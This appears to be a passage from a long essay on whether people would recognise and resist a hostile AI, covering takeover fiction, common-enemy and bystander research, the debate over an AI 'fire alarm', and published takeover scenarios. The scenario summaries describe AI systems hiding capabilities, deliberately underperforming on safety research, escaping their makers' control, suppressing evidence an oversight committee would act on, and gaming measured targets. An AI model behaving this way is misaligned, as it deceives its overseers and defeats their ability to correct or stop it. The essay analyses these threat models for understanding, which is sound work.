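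An open declaration of hostility is convenient for a storyteller, because a film lasts about two hours and a realistic argument over whether an AI caused a power cut could take up most of that time.

It is less obvious why the machine would announce its hostility. Colossus has a good reason, because it wants people alive and obedient, and a threat can deter only those who have heard it. A machine that simply wants people gone would gain nothing by telling them. The robots in *R.U.R.* write to one another, Skynet strikes without warning, and Archos hides behind apparent malfunctions until it is ready. AI researchers who write takeover scenarios usually reach the same conclusion and keep their machines quiet until it is too late to stop them.

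Scholars of AI in fiction have noticed that the machines in such stories tend to start out as tools of human power. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, mostly from the English-speaking West, for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and found four common hopes, each paired with a fear. The hope of dominance, in which AI gives its owners power over their enemies, is paired with the fear of an uprising, in which the AI turns that power on them.

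The pairing helps explain why the machines already have the weapons when they revolt. It also affects whom people blame, because a country that builds an AI to fight a rival will naturally suspect that rival when missiles are launched, even if the AI launched them. The leaders in *Colossus* make a similar mistake when they cut the link because they distrust each other.

Dihal's chapter *Enslaved Minds* (2020) reads stories of AI revolt alongside the history of slavery. Like a rebel slave, Radius has a grievance, a will and a voice. When Domin reads the robots' manifesto, he asks who taught them such phrases. A reader brought up on these stories might expect a dangerous machine to resent its masters and say so. Cave, Dihal and other researchers argued in a 2018 report for the Royal Society that popular portrayals focus too much on humanlike robots and give a misleading picture of the technology.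 Someone watching for an angry robot could easily overlook a polite program that has quietly copied itself to another server.

### Kill everyone, or spare the obedient

The machines' terms matter as much as the clarity of their message. A more frightening enemy does not by itself make people readier to fight. If war with a machine multiplies both the gain from success (b) and the loss from joining a failed effort (c) by a hundred, the bar for joining stays at 80%, as in the water strike.

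The robots in *R.U.R.* intend to kill everyone. A person who stays at home will die too, so joining a failed defence adds almost no risk. If c falls to 0.1 while b stays at 1, the bar drops to about 9%. A declaration would be most likely to produce resistance in this situation, provided that people still had the means to resist. They would still be tempted to hide. Reese spent his childhood hiding from patrol machines, and somebody with a good hiding place has more to lose by fighting than somebody in a camp.

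Colossus offers much better terms. People who obey get peace and plenty, and people who interfere die. These terms keep c high for each potential rebel, however well everyone understands the situation. The offer might also win supporters. In Jones's sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), a sect worships the machine while a secret fellowship plots against it. The plotters succeed only with help from Martians.

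Real enemies have used separate bargains in the same way. Hitler had written in *Mein Kampf* of conquering land in the east, yet Stalin signed a pact with him in August 1939. Britain and the Soviet Union became allies only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Churchill had long denounced communism, but he promised the Soviets help on the day of the invasion. The alliance lasted until victory, and the Cold War followed. An AI that had studied this history might attack one country while promising another safety.

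### Does a common enemy unite people?

In September 1987, Ronald Reagan told the United Nations General Assembly that he sometimes thought how quickly the world's differences would vanish "if we were facing an alien threat from outside this world". He then suggested that war was already such a threat. He had raised the idea with Mikhail Gorbachev at their Geneva summit two years earlier. Gorbachev later said that Reagan had asked whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States, and that he had told Reagan it would.

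The experiment people most often cite for this idea took place at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma, in 1954. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues brought 22 boys, aged about eleven, in two groups, which named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. The boys were white, Protestant and middle-class, and didn't know one another beforehand. The groups spent about a week apart and then competed in a tournament for prizes. They soon burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Bringing them together for meals and films didn't reduce the hostility, and the meals led to food fights.

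The researchers then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. They blocked the camp's water supply and blamed vandals, so all the boys had to search for the fault. Both groups had to pool their money to hire a film. When a food truck appeared to break down, both groups pulled it with a rope. No single problem ended the hostility, and the boys went back to insulting each other after fixing the water supply. But their friendships changed over the series of problems. At the end of the competition, 6.4% of the friends that Rattlers named were Eagles, and 7.5% of the friends that Eagles named were Rattlers. By the end of the camp, these had risen to 36.4% and 23.2%.

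This is evidence for shared goals more than for common enemies. The vandals were only a cover story, and nobody fought them. Sherif had used a common enemy in a 1949 camp study, when the researchers brought rival groups together to play against a team from outside. It worked, but he left it out in 1954 because uniting some groups against others could lead to larger conflicts. That objection is weaker if the outsider is an AI and every human group is on the same side. A bigger problem is that the adults chose tasks the boys could manage, in an order that let trust build up. A hostile AI would have no reason to do this.

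Sherif's 1953 attempt in New York State, which Gina Perry describes in *The Lost Boys* (2018), went differently and in some ways fits the problem of AI better. The boys had made friends before the researchers divided them, and when the staff secretly played tricks to turn the groups against each other, the boys refused to blame one another. They came to suspect the adults, and Sherif abandoned the experiment. The boys had worked out together who was manipulating them, without being told. It helped that they already trusted one another and that the people they suspected were in the same camp.

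Economists have studied when a common threat makes people cooperate. Kris De Jaegher reviewed work from several disciplines in *Common-Enemy Effects* (2021). In a 2016 paper, he and Britta Hoyer showed that a harsher threat can increase or decrease cooperation.

For example, suppose machines are raiding two towns in a valley. Running a guard post takes 1 unit of a town's resources, and keeping out all the raids is worth 4 units to each town. While the raids are weak, each post stops half of them, which is worth 2 units to each town. Opening a post therefore gains a town 2 units and uses 1, whatever its neighbour does, so both towns open one.

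Now suppose the raids become so heavy that a single post stops nothing. If both towns have posts, a town that closes its own saves 1 but loses all 4 of its protection. Previously it would have lost only 2. De Jaegher and Hoyer call this the boomerang effect, because desertion now hurts the deserter more. But if neither town has a post, opening one costs 1 and achieves nothing. They call this the sucker effect. If p is the chance that the neighbour has a post, running one is now worth

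3p − (1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is more than 25%. Against the weak enemy, the towns did not need to trust each other at all.

So a stronger enemy can hold an existing alliance together but make a new one harder to start. If that is right, an AI's declaration of hostility would most help people who are already organised to some degree, such as armies, unions and close communities. On this view, Wilson's choice of the Osage Nation as a centre of resistance looks more realistic than an army of strangers would. Governments that had never agreed on anything about AI would be in a weaker position, even if each came to understand the danger.

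*Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020), by Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray, tested the idea with robots in six studies totaling 3,312 participants. In the first study, people who were more anxious about robot workers were less anxious about human groups other than their own. Because that correlation could have many causes, the researchers reminded some participants in later studies of the growing robot workforce and compared them with others. The reminders reduced prejudice, made people more willing to accept members of other groups as leaders or relatives, and led participants in an economic simulation to pay members of different groups more equally. The last two studies suggested that this happened because thinking about robots made people see humanity as a single group.

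These results are encouraging for Reagan's theory, but the studies measured something milder than resistance. Their robots competed with people for work and didn't attack them. Participants reported attitudes and divided imaginary wages, so nobody had to risk anything for a member of another group. A person could think more warmly of foreigners and still doubt that they would turn up to fight. The studies also can't show whether the warmth would survive months of shortages and fear.

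Other research on automation suggests the opposite. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz, 2020) reported twelve studies, some based on decades of survey data from the United States and Europe, and found that people who worried more about automation viewed immigrants more negatively. Both papers may be right. A robot can make all humans seem alike by comparison, but it can also make jobs seem scarce, and people who fear scarcity often become hostile to outsiders. Which effect is stronger might depend on whether people first see an AI as an alien or as a cause of unemployment.

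An open attack could unite people against an enemy and also lead some of them to attack neighbours they associate with it. In Gallup's polls, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51% just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 90% less than two weeks later. The FBI counted 28 anti-Muslim hate-crime incidents in 2000 and 481 in 2001. If an AI declared its hostility, the obvious people to blame would be the engineers who built it, and they might also be the ones who knew how to switch it off.

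## Will there be a "fire alarm" for dangerous AI?

An AI that attacks openly leaves no doubt about who the enemy is, but by then it may be too late to fight. People who want to act sooner need some earlier event to bring them together. One candidate is a display of AI ability so striking that nobody could go on treating the danger as science fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay that no such event will come before AGI itself. His argument has four steps:

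1. People who face an ambiguous danger look to one another to decide how worried to be, and each of them tries to look calm.
2. A fire alarm gets them out of the building by making it socially safe to leave. It adds little evidence of a fire.
3. No development in AI will do the same job, because experts don't agree on any sign that AGI is near.
4. Anyone who waits for such a sign before acting will therefore wait too long.

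Yudkowsky wrote mainly for people who thought it was too early to work on AI safety, but his argument applies equally to anyone who plans to resist once the danger is obvious.

### Smoke through the vent

The first step relies heavily on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire in a small room, and after a few minutes white smoke began coming through a wall vent. The researchers watched through a one-way mirror to see whether anyone would report it.

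Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students who knew nothing about the experiment sat together, somebody reported it in three of eight groups (38%). Of the students who sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, 10% reported it.

Only one of the 24 students in the groups of three got up in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant. If each had acted independently, with the same 25% chance of staying put as the solitary students, all three would have stayed put in about 1.6% of groups (0.25³), and more than 98% of groups would have reported the smoke.

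The students who stayed said afterwards that they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire. They took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour. Two of them thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly, and this didn't seem to bother them.

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each student is uneasy but tries not to show it, sees the others looking calm for the same reason, and concludes that there is nothing to worry about. *Defending Others Online* traces this to "cascading faulty assumptions", because each person's inaction becomes evidence for the next person. In an earlier post, *Bystander Apathy*, Yudkowsky distinguished it from diffusion of responsibility, in which people hope that somebody else will go first. An alarm can end pluralistic ignorance, but it may not reduce diffusion of responsibility and may even increase it, as in the experiments where people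 in larger groups left a job to some other volunteer.

It is less clear why other people's calm affects people so strongly. Yudkowsky thinks people in this position are afraid of looking foolish and mistake that fear for doubt about the fire. Latané and Darley leaned towards a simpler explanation, that people surrounded by calm faces fail to see the smoke as dangerous. They had already found that people respond less to an emergency when others know about it, even if those others can't see how they respond, so embarrassment can't fully explain the effect. A psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, adds that people are less alert to their surroundings when they are with others.

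These explanations call for different remedies. If engineers at an AI company are hiding their fear from one another, they need permission to show it. If they have concluded from one another's calm that nothing is wrong, permission won't help, and they need better evidence.

### A street fight is easier to recognise

Later research supports the first step much better for ambiguous dangers than for obvious ones. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The effect was weaker in emergencies that people perceived as dangerous, and when the bystanders were ordinary people rather than actors told to do nothing. The 10% figure therefore probably exaggerates the effect in a room full of real colleagues.

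An earlier experiment by Fischer, reported by the British Psychological Society, shows how much the situation can affect whether bystanders help. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

In 2019 Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, went through security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm the situation or help a victim. On average about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four of them stepped in. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%. (The researchers counted everyone except the two people in conflict as a bystander, so some of the helpers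 may have been friends.)

This is consistent with the bystander effect, because each person in a crowd may be less likely to act than if they were alone, even though the crowd is more likely to include somebody who does. In the smoke-filled room experiment, however, groups were less likely to report the smoke at all than one person alone.

*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* (2025) goes further than the summary by Fischer and colleagues, which reports a weaker effect overall and no negative effect in certain cases. It concludes from a review of the research that the bystander effect doesn't hold at all in violent or dangerous emergencies. But danger may not explain the difference. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* (2025) cites camera research in which the level of danger was unrelated to whether bystanders intervened. The filmed conflicts are, however, all hard to mistake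 for anything else. A new AI model that does its work well and might one day be dangerous is much more like smoke than like a street fight, so the first step of Yudkowsky's argument holds up best in the kind of case where he needs it.

### What does a fire alarm do?

Yudkowsky can't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. He says smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of fire, yet people who sit through smoke will get up for an alarm. He concludes that they already had enough evidence, but needed assurance that nobody would laugh at them for leaving.

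Grace begins her 2021 reply by pointing out that people often stay where they are when a fire alarm rings. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants sitting with actors stay in their seats even though an alarm is also ringing. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait until a fire warden tells them what to do, then move quickly. Ten people died in the 1979 Woolworths fire in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant, and by some accounts diners had been unwilling to leave before they had finished or paid. Some of this evidence is weak, because the actors had been told to sit still and Grace herself isn't sure how well supported the story about the diners is.

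She also objects on logical grounds that if people know others sometimes ignore alarms, an alarm can't make it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, because everyone has to wonder whether others will ignore this one. This is correct for strict common knowledge, but an alarm can work without it. By Monderer and Samet's weaker standard, people only have to be sure enough that the others will take the alarm as a reason to leave. They needn't be very sure, because someone who ends up alone in a car park for ten minutes loses very little.

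Grace thinks the most important function of a fire alarm may be the obvious one of alerting people who are asleep or at the other end of the building. Alarms also make a painful noise, and in schools and dormitories they are backed by authority, so anyone who stays inside will have to argue with the fire brigade. Finally, they give a cautious person a reason to leave besides having smelled smoke. Grace suggests that a frail mother who insisted on going outside at the first sign of smoke would serve this last purpose just as well, because her son could leave without looking scared.

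Many of these jobs can be done gradually, without a single moment when everyone responds. An engineer who is worried about AI can cite a survey of researchers instead of a hunch, which makes her easier to take seriously even if few of her colleagues have read the survey.

Grace doubts that the fear of seeming fearful is the main obstacle. She finds it similarly hard to wear a cape in public, and expects that even if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window, it would be hard to leave a room full of people filling in questionnaires. In all these cases, a person departs from what the group is doing, which can look like trying to lead it. If a student in the smoky room announced that he was going outside because he was unreasonably cautious, Grace thinks this would make it easier for him to leave, whereas it would make leaving harder if the problem were a fear of looking frightened.

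### Why experts don't agree on a sign

Yudkowsky claims that people will always be able to argue about whether something is a warning sign of AGI, though he doesn't deny that there will be warning signs before it arrives.

Part of the reason is that a breakthrough can feel equally far away when it is two years off and when it is fifty years off. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. One reader of the essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of further rolls is always 20, however many have already failed. A careful forecaster will therefore still say 20 just before the 1 comes up, which is the correct estimate but gives no warning.

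Most experts are also poorly placed to see a breakthrough coming. The timing depends on what the leading project's researchers know, and almost everyone else knows less. Sceptical researchers judge how far off a breakthrough is by how hard their own work feels, but work at the frontier always feels hard, even when a breakthrough is close.

Each time a machine passes a test of intelligence, people also change their view of the test. Chess once seemed to require general intelligence, but IBM's Deep Blue computer's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly showed that a machine could play chess without it. Machines' first impressive feats will tend to be ones whose difficulty people had overestimated, so there will usually be a reasonable argument for not being alarmed.

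Yudkowsky once asked a panel of eminent AI researchers, who had been agreeing that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, at a time when AI systems were scoring between 50% and 60%.

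Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 researchers that Grace and others published in 2017. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a date 121 years away for a 50% chance. Others were asked the same question about every *task*, and they said 44 years. He takes the gap as a sign that the respondents had no real model of AI progress. A commenter offered the milder explanation that the first group had already given dates for several particular occupations, and might have felt obliged to put "all occupations" later than any of them. Even so, if a change of wording can move the answer by 77 years, such forecasts are too unreliable to serve as an alarm.

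If all this is right, the fourth step looks hard to avoid. Yudkowsky cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that if aliens were due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. He also suggests a test for a researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by some date and feels too uncertain to act. The researcher imagines that everyone else on Earth gives the same estimate and agrees about what to do at that probability. If acting would then seem easy, uncertainty about AGI was not the obstacle.

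### Worry that grows without an alarm

Grace is agnostic about whether there will be a fire alarm for AGI, but she denies that people need one. She says that when real smoke enters a room, someone asks whether anyone else can smell something. Someone else thinks they might, and a third person gets up to look. People disguise their concern as curiosity or a joke and see how others react.

A group's expressed concern can also fall as people react to each other. Grace and some colleagues were once standing in a square in a foreign city when they heard a very loud bang. They joked about bombs, replied with more jokes, and changed the subject. Grace was still worried and looked it up on her phone.

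Grace thinks that societies have responded to most risks through accumulating evidence and a few people willing to be embarrassed early. Her examples include the ozone layer and genetic engineering, and she knows of no single moment when worrying about either became acceptable. Each person who speaks up makes it a little easier for the next, as in Granovetter's crowd. Eventually the worried people form a camp with its own loyalties, and a member may then be embarrassed *not* to sound alarmed. Grace advises correcting for a bias towards looking relaxed, without assuming that everyone will be paralysed until the end.

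Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised her essay for his *Alignment Newsletter*. He took her main complaint to be that Yudkowsky's picture is too discrete, with people paralysed before a single event and acting after it. Shah saw much of his own work as incremental, producing better evidence and fitting the arguments to particular audiences.

The best objection to Grace came from a commenter who agreed that alarms are rare but thought this was very bad news, citing Covid-19, the *Challenger* shuttle, Chernobyl and global warming. Grace's cases show that societies can act without an alarm, but not that they usually act in time. Another commenter questioned her use of a survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5% chance of causing something as bad as extinction. Grace took this to mean that researchers agree the risk is serious, but a researcher can give that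 estimate and carry on working as before.

Paul Christiano mostly agrees with Yudkowsky here, though he disagrees with him about a great deal. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that there is "not necessarily any 'fire alarm'", and that there probably won't be a strong consensus until AI systems already pose a meaningful annual risk of catastrophe. He thinks even a consensus might not help much, because the world could easily respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he gave humanity about a 50% chance of rising to a challenge like this, and the pandemic made him less confident.

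Christiano expects many more visible warning signs than Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that conceals its abilities while it waits for a chance to act. Christiano replies that companies train their systems to do impressive things, so before an AI can do something catastrophic, others will have openly done something slightly less impressive. If he is right, people will have plenty of evidence to debate, but they still may not agree about the threat.

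### A list of possible alarms

In 2021, the investor and blogger Peter McCluskey tried to describe what an alarm might look like. He defined it roughly as something that makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, the author of a recent book on AI safety, did at the time. He assigned probabilities to several scenarios, but said he had made the numbers up and wouldn't defend them. They add up to more than 100% because several of the scenarios could happen together.

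| Scenario | Chance of an alarm | Chance of a false alarm, or of no clear alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants or employees conspicuously misbehave | 30% | 30% |
| Investors put billions into brand-new AI companies | 20% | 15% |
| Companies spend around $100 billion a year on computing | 20% | 10% |
| Leading experts come to agree that the danger is near | 15% | |
| Self-rewriting malware spreads out of control | 10% | 60% |
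| Military leaders start an AI arms race | 8% | |
| A video-game character harms the company that owns it | 8% | |
| Scientists copy a human mind into a computer first | 8% | |
| A peaceful national project, like the Moon landings | 5%, with the risks played down | |
| AI gets better than people in one field after another | | 15% |
| AI secretly advises politicians | | 5% |
| AI passes a strict Turing test but seems harmless | | 5% |

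He gave another 0.1% to an AI unexpectedly winning the US presidency, and 15% to some alarm he hadn't thought of. He gave a 25% chance that there would be neither an alarm nor an interesting story about its absence.

McCluskey thought malware was six times as likely to cause serious damage without anyone focusing on AI as to set off an alarm about AI, because people would blame its author. Even a machine passing a strict Turing test, in which skilled judges try to tell a machine from a person, could reassure people. If the machine then couldn't keep a job for more than a few weeks, they might conclude that humans have some ability no software can match.

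### Signs that have come and gone

Several of the proposed signs have now appeared. One researcher correctly predicted that AI would not master Winograd schemas within two years, but language models passed 90% accuracy on them in 2019, soon after the deadline, and few people outside the field noticed.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, came much closer to being an alarm. Yudkowsky had predicted that, near the end, sceptics would still be saying that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. Within months of the release, millions of people were having such conversations with ChatGPT. A commenter under his essay found it pretty smart in conversation and asked whether it was already an AGI or whether they were misjudging it.

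In the spring of 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

By Grace's reasoning, that statement was more like a fire alarm than the chatbot was. She had written that Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was arguably more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, because somebody else was taking responsibility for judging the danger. After the statement, a researcher who publicly discussed extinction could point to the people who ran the industry. But nobody paused, and the companies whose heads had signed the statement went on to train larger models. Other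 prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, continued to dismiss the fear.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Several years earlier, Yudkowsky had publicly given this at least a 16% chance of happening by 2025, and Christiano had given it less than 8%. A commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* counts the bet among Christiano's missteps, but still thinks Christiano has the somewhat better record as a forecaster. So the result didn't settle which of them to believe, even though it was a sign both had named in advance and neither had expected.

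AI models have since done well on harder tests. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to measure further progress. The same month, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles on which no leading model had reached 1% in March. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, disputed that it was. Some heads of AI companies called for a slower pace that month, but this followed a summer of harmful incidents, so it is hard to attribute their calls to the test scores.

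Some of McCluskey's signs have also appeared. New AI companies have raised billions of dollars with hardly any product to sell, and Alphabet alone planned about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, though not all of it for AI. About three years after McCluskey wrote his list, one reader reviewed it and thought several items were already close, but found the connection between signs and responses "pretty random", except possibly in the spring of 2023.

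### Which parts hold up

Yudkowsky's third step still holds, at least in a narrow form. Several events that people had named beforehand as signs have happened, and none produced agreement that it was time to act. The prediction is less impressive than it sounds, because a sign that people argue about is by definition not an alarm. Still, ChatGPT or the mathematics results could have produced that agreement and proved him wrong.

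His forecast that opinion would stay much the same until very near the end has proved less accurate. He expected the heads of major AI groups to go on ridiculing talk of human extinction, but by 2023 several of them had signed a warning about it. Part of the forecast could still prove right if the end is very near. The change looks a lot like the gradual growth of concern that Grace describes, in which a few people speak up first and make it less embarrassing for others to do so.

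But Grace's account mostly explains how people come to voice a fear, and resistance requires more than that. An engineer can now say at lunch that AI might kill everyone without much risk to her reputation, but she would still lose as much as ever by refusing alone to work on the next model. In terms of the water strike, years of open discussion have made it easier to complain about the water but have done much less to convince any household that its neighbours will stop paying.

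The fourth step needs the most revision. If no alarm is coming, waiting for one is a mistake, but better evidence may still arrive. The evidence has already changed enormously since 2017. Waiting for a particular sign can be reasonable if people write down in advance what the sign is and what they will do when they see it. Yudkowsky himself asks for something similar when he says that anyone who wants to delay should produce a schedule.

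Grace adds that fire alarms are designed by people, who chose how much smoke should set them off, wired up the siren and decided that everyone must leave. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that children practise leaving for years before they need to. An alarm for AI would similarly need a measurable threshold, a precaution to take when it is crossed and an authority that people will obey, all settled before people are in a situation where showing fear would embarrass them. AI companies have been writing such thresholds into their safety policies since 2023, but because they set the thresholds themselves, they can also change them.

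## How do takeover stories without an alarm keep people from recognising the threat?

In the takeover scenarios that AI researchers and philosophers write, the machines rarely declare war and people rarely get anything like a fire alarm. Most people in these scenarios never reach shared recognition of the threat, and the rest reach it too late for it to help much.

Five obstacles to human resistance recur in these stories. An AI may hide what it is doing. The first clear sign of a takeover may be the act that completes it. Change may be so gradual that no particular day stands out. People may see the harm but blame something else for it. Or they may recognise the threat and still be unable to stop it. Some of these obstacles require a scheming AI, one that deliberately deceives people to gain power, but others could arise even if every AI did what its users asked.

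### An AI that hides

The best-known version of the hidden takeover is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Researchers build an AI that improves its own design until it is much cleverer than they are. In a "covert preparation phase", the AI then works out a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become, acts docile, and talks or hacks its way onto the internet if its makers have kept it off. It acts openly only when it no longer needs secrecy, possibly by killing everyone at once.

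During the covert phase, people see only good behaviour, and Bostrom explains how that could mislead a reasonable public. In his scenario, a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, a military drone fires on civilians, and investigators trace both accidents to errors of judgement by the software. Later systems are cleverer and make fewer mistakes. After some years, people conclude that smarter AI is safer, and those who predicted disaster look foolish. The conclusion holds until some system is clever enough to understand that behaving well is the way to gain its freedom, and that system's record would look even better than its predecessors'.

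It is hard to argue about whether an AI is concealing hostile aims. One would expect a spotless record from both a safe AI and a patient, hostile one, so such a record is weak evidence either way.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that a hidden takeover wouldn't need superhuman cunning. He supposes that AI systems have roughly human abilities. By his estimate, the computers that trained the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Most copies would do their jobs, while a few would persuade, pay or threaten people into renting servers and property for them, and these sites would officially belong to humans. The authorities might notice that the AIs at one site were gathering resources and breaking rules, yet have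 no idea how large the operation was, so it is mainly the scale of the threat that would stay hidden.

Karnofsky answers the objection that people would see warning signs by pointing out that there are also warning signs before a revolution. A discontented population mostly avoids small, doomed revolts, then rises quickly when it sees a real chance of winning. This is close to Kuran's account of 1989, with the AIs as the greengrocers and humanity as the government they take by surprise. But like the greengrocers, each AI would have to guess whether the others would join, and AIs with different goals might not. Karnofsky thinks there is a reasonable chance that AIs would cooperate more easily with one another than with people, since they would probably have had very similar training.

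In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable. Sable conceals its aims, gets copies of itself out of the company's control, and collects money and human helpers. It then releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer. Everybody sees the epidemic, but people turn to AI for treatments and labour to replace the sick, which gives Sable more computers and robots. The public knows that something is terribly wrong, but because it lacks the other three beliefs, its response makes the AI stronger.

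### A leak that settles nothing

An AI's concealment can also fail without leading people to a shared recognition of the threat. AI 2027 is a month-by-month forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company with a Chinese rival, DeepCent, close behind. It has two endings, a race and a slowdown.

For most of 2027, how much people know depends on their position. By May the President has seen an early version of the AI system Agent-3, while America's allies have not been told about it. OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear they might talk. In July it releases a cheaper version of Agent-3, and the public can tell that something big is happening but can't agree on what.

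In September OpenBrain finishes Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and has begun to work against its makers. Agent-3 discovers that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research. Noise should make a system worse, so Agent-4 may have been deliberately doing that research badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its tasks give it no reason to. But the probes are prone to false alarms, and AI systems often behave oddly for no sinister reason. The safety team sets out its concerns in an internal memo.

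In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The public learns that OpenBrain has a secret AI, that an insider thinks it is out of control, and that it could help make biological weapons and do most office jobs. In response, Congress issues subpoenas, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in.

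This is the closest the story comes to shared recognition, but people still agree only that AI is a problem, not on what the problem is. Some legislators want to stop it because of unemployment, others because of the weapons, and others because it may be working against its makers. Only the last group holds the third belief, that the AI is hostile or beyond control. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots have also been feeding the backlash, so anyone who wants to dismiss it has an easy excuse.

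The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, and announces that OpenBrain used to be out of control but now has proper supervision. This gives a worried citizen good reason to leave the matter to the committee. Because the announcement is public, she also knows that her neighbours have heard it and will probably do the same.

In AI 2027, worried researchers ask a ten-member committee to stop using Agent-4. Their colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that the rival company DeepCent is only two months behind. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, so two changed votes would have reversed the result. In the other ending, it slows down. Public recognition brings the question to the committee but doesn't determine its decision, since both endings start from the same memo, headlines and public anger.

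After the vote, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not their cause, and Agent-4 becomes more careful. In November its successor, Agent-5, learns what kind of evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure none appears. China's leader, frightened by his own experts, offers large concessions for a treaty, and most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when he is winning, and he sides with them. The forecast gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which people could plausibly have kept control. That leaves about two months after the leak, during which the public waits for the committee.

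These details are guesses, and the forecast itself compares predicting such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The human part of the story is easier to judge, and most of it (the subpoenas, the committee, the argument about China) requires no one to act unusually.

### The first clear sign comes last

For the next two and a half years, nothing visibly goes wrong. The economy booms, politicians compensate people who lose their jobs, and the AI safety community becomes a joke because the disasters it predicted haven't happened. A few people say that Agent-5 is gathering power, but their evidence is circumstantial. Others ignore these warnings because earlier scares about AI-made bioweapons and market crashes came to nothing.

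In one takeover story, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart have secretly merged their interests in a new system, Consensus-1, by late 2029. Everyone knows that the AIs would win a war against humanity, and this is close to common knowledge. But people see no sign of hostility, and they trust the AIs more with every week that passes without a betrayal.

Whether people should trust an AI more after weeks without an attack depends on how they expect a hostile AI to behave. Suppose they start with a 50% estimate that the AI is hostile, and assume that a hostile AI would have a 10% chance of attacking in any given week. After 20 quiet weeks, their estimate should fall to about 11%. But if a hostile AI would wait until it was sure of winning, the weeks before that point would be quiet whether or not the AI was hostile, so their estimate should still be 50%.

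Consensus-1 is the second kind. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Clarity about the threat rises from almost nothing to its maximum in an afternoon, about two and a half years after the point of no return.

A takeover this sudden requires an AI that can safely wait. In late 2027 Agent-5 considers an open coup but rejects it because people could probably still shut it down. It has time to entrench itself instead, and Consensus-1 later has no rival. An AI that expected its makers to replace it next month would have to choose between acting early, when people might still defeat it, and never acting. A sudden takeover is therefore more plausible when one AI, or an alliance of AIs, is already far ahead.

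### No day stands out

Other scenarios have no attack, or place it at the end of a long decline. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways people could lose control. In the first, machines get steadily better at hitting targets that people can measure, and the targets stop matching what people want. For example, the police can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging reports, and a politician can solve a problem or only seem to solve it.

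A town might pay its water company a bonus whenever complaints fall. The company could clean the pipes, but an AI told to reduce complaints might find it cheaper to make the complaint form impossible to finish. If complaints then drop from 500 a month to 20, the figure will hide the fault from officials, and a household that still tastes metal will look it up and conclude that hardly anybody else minds.

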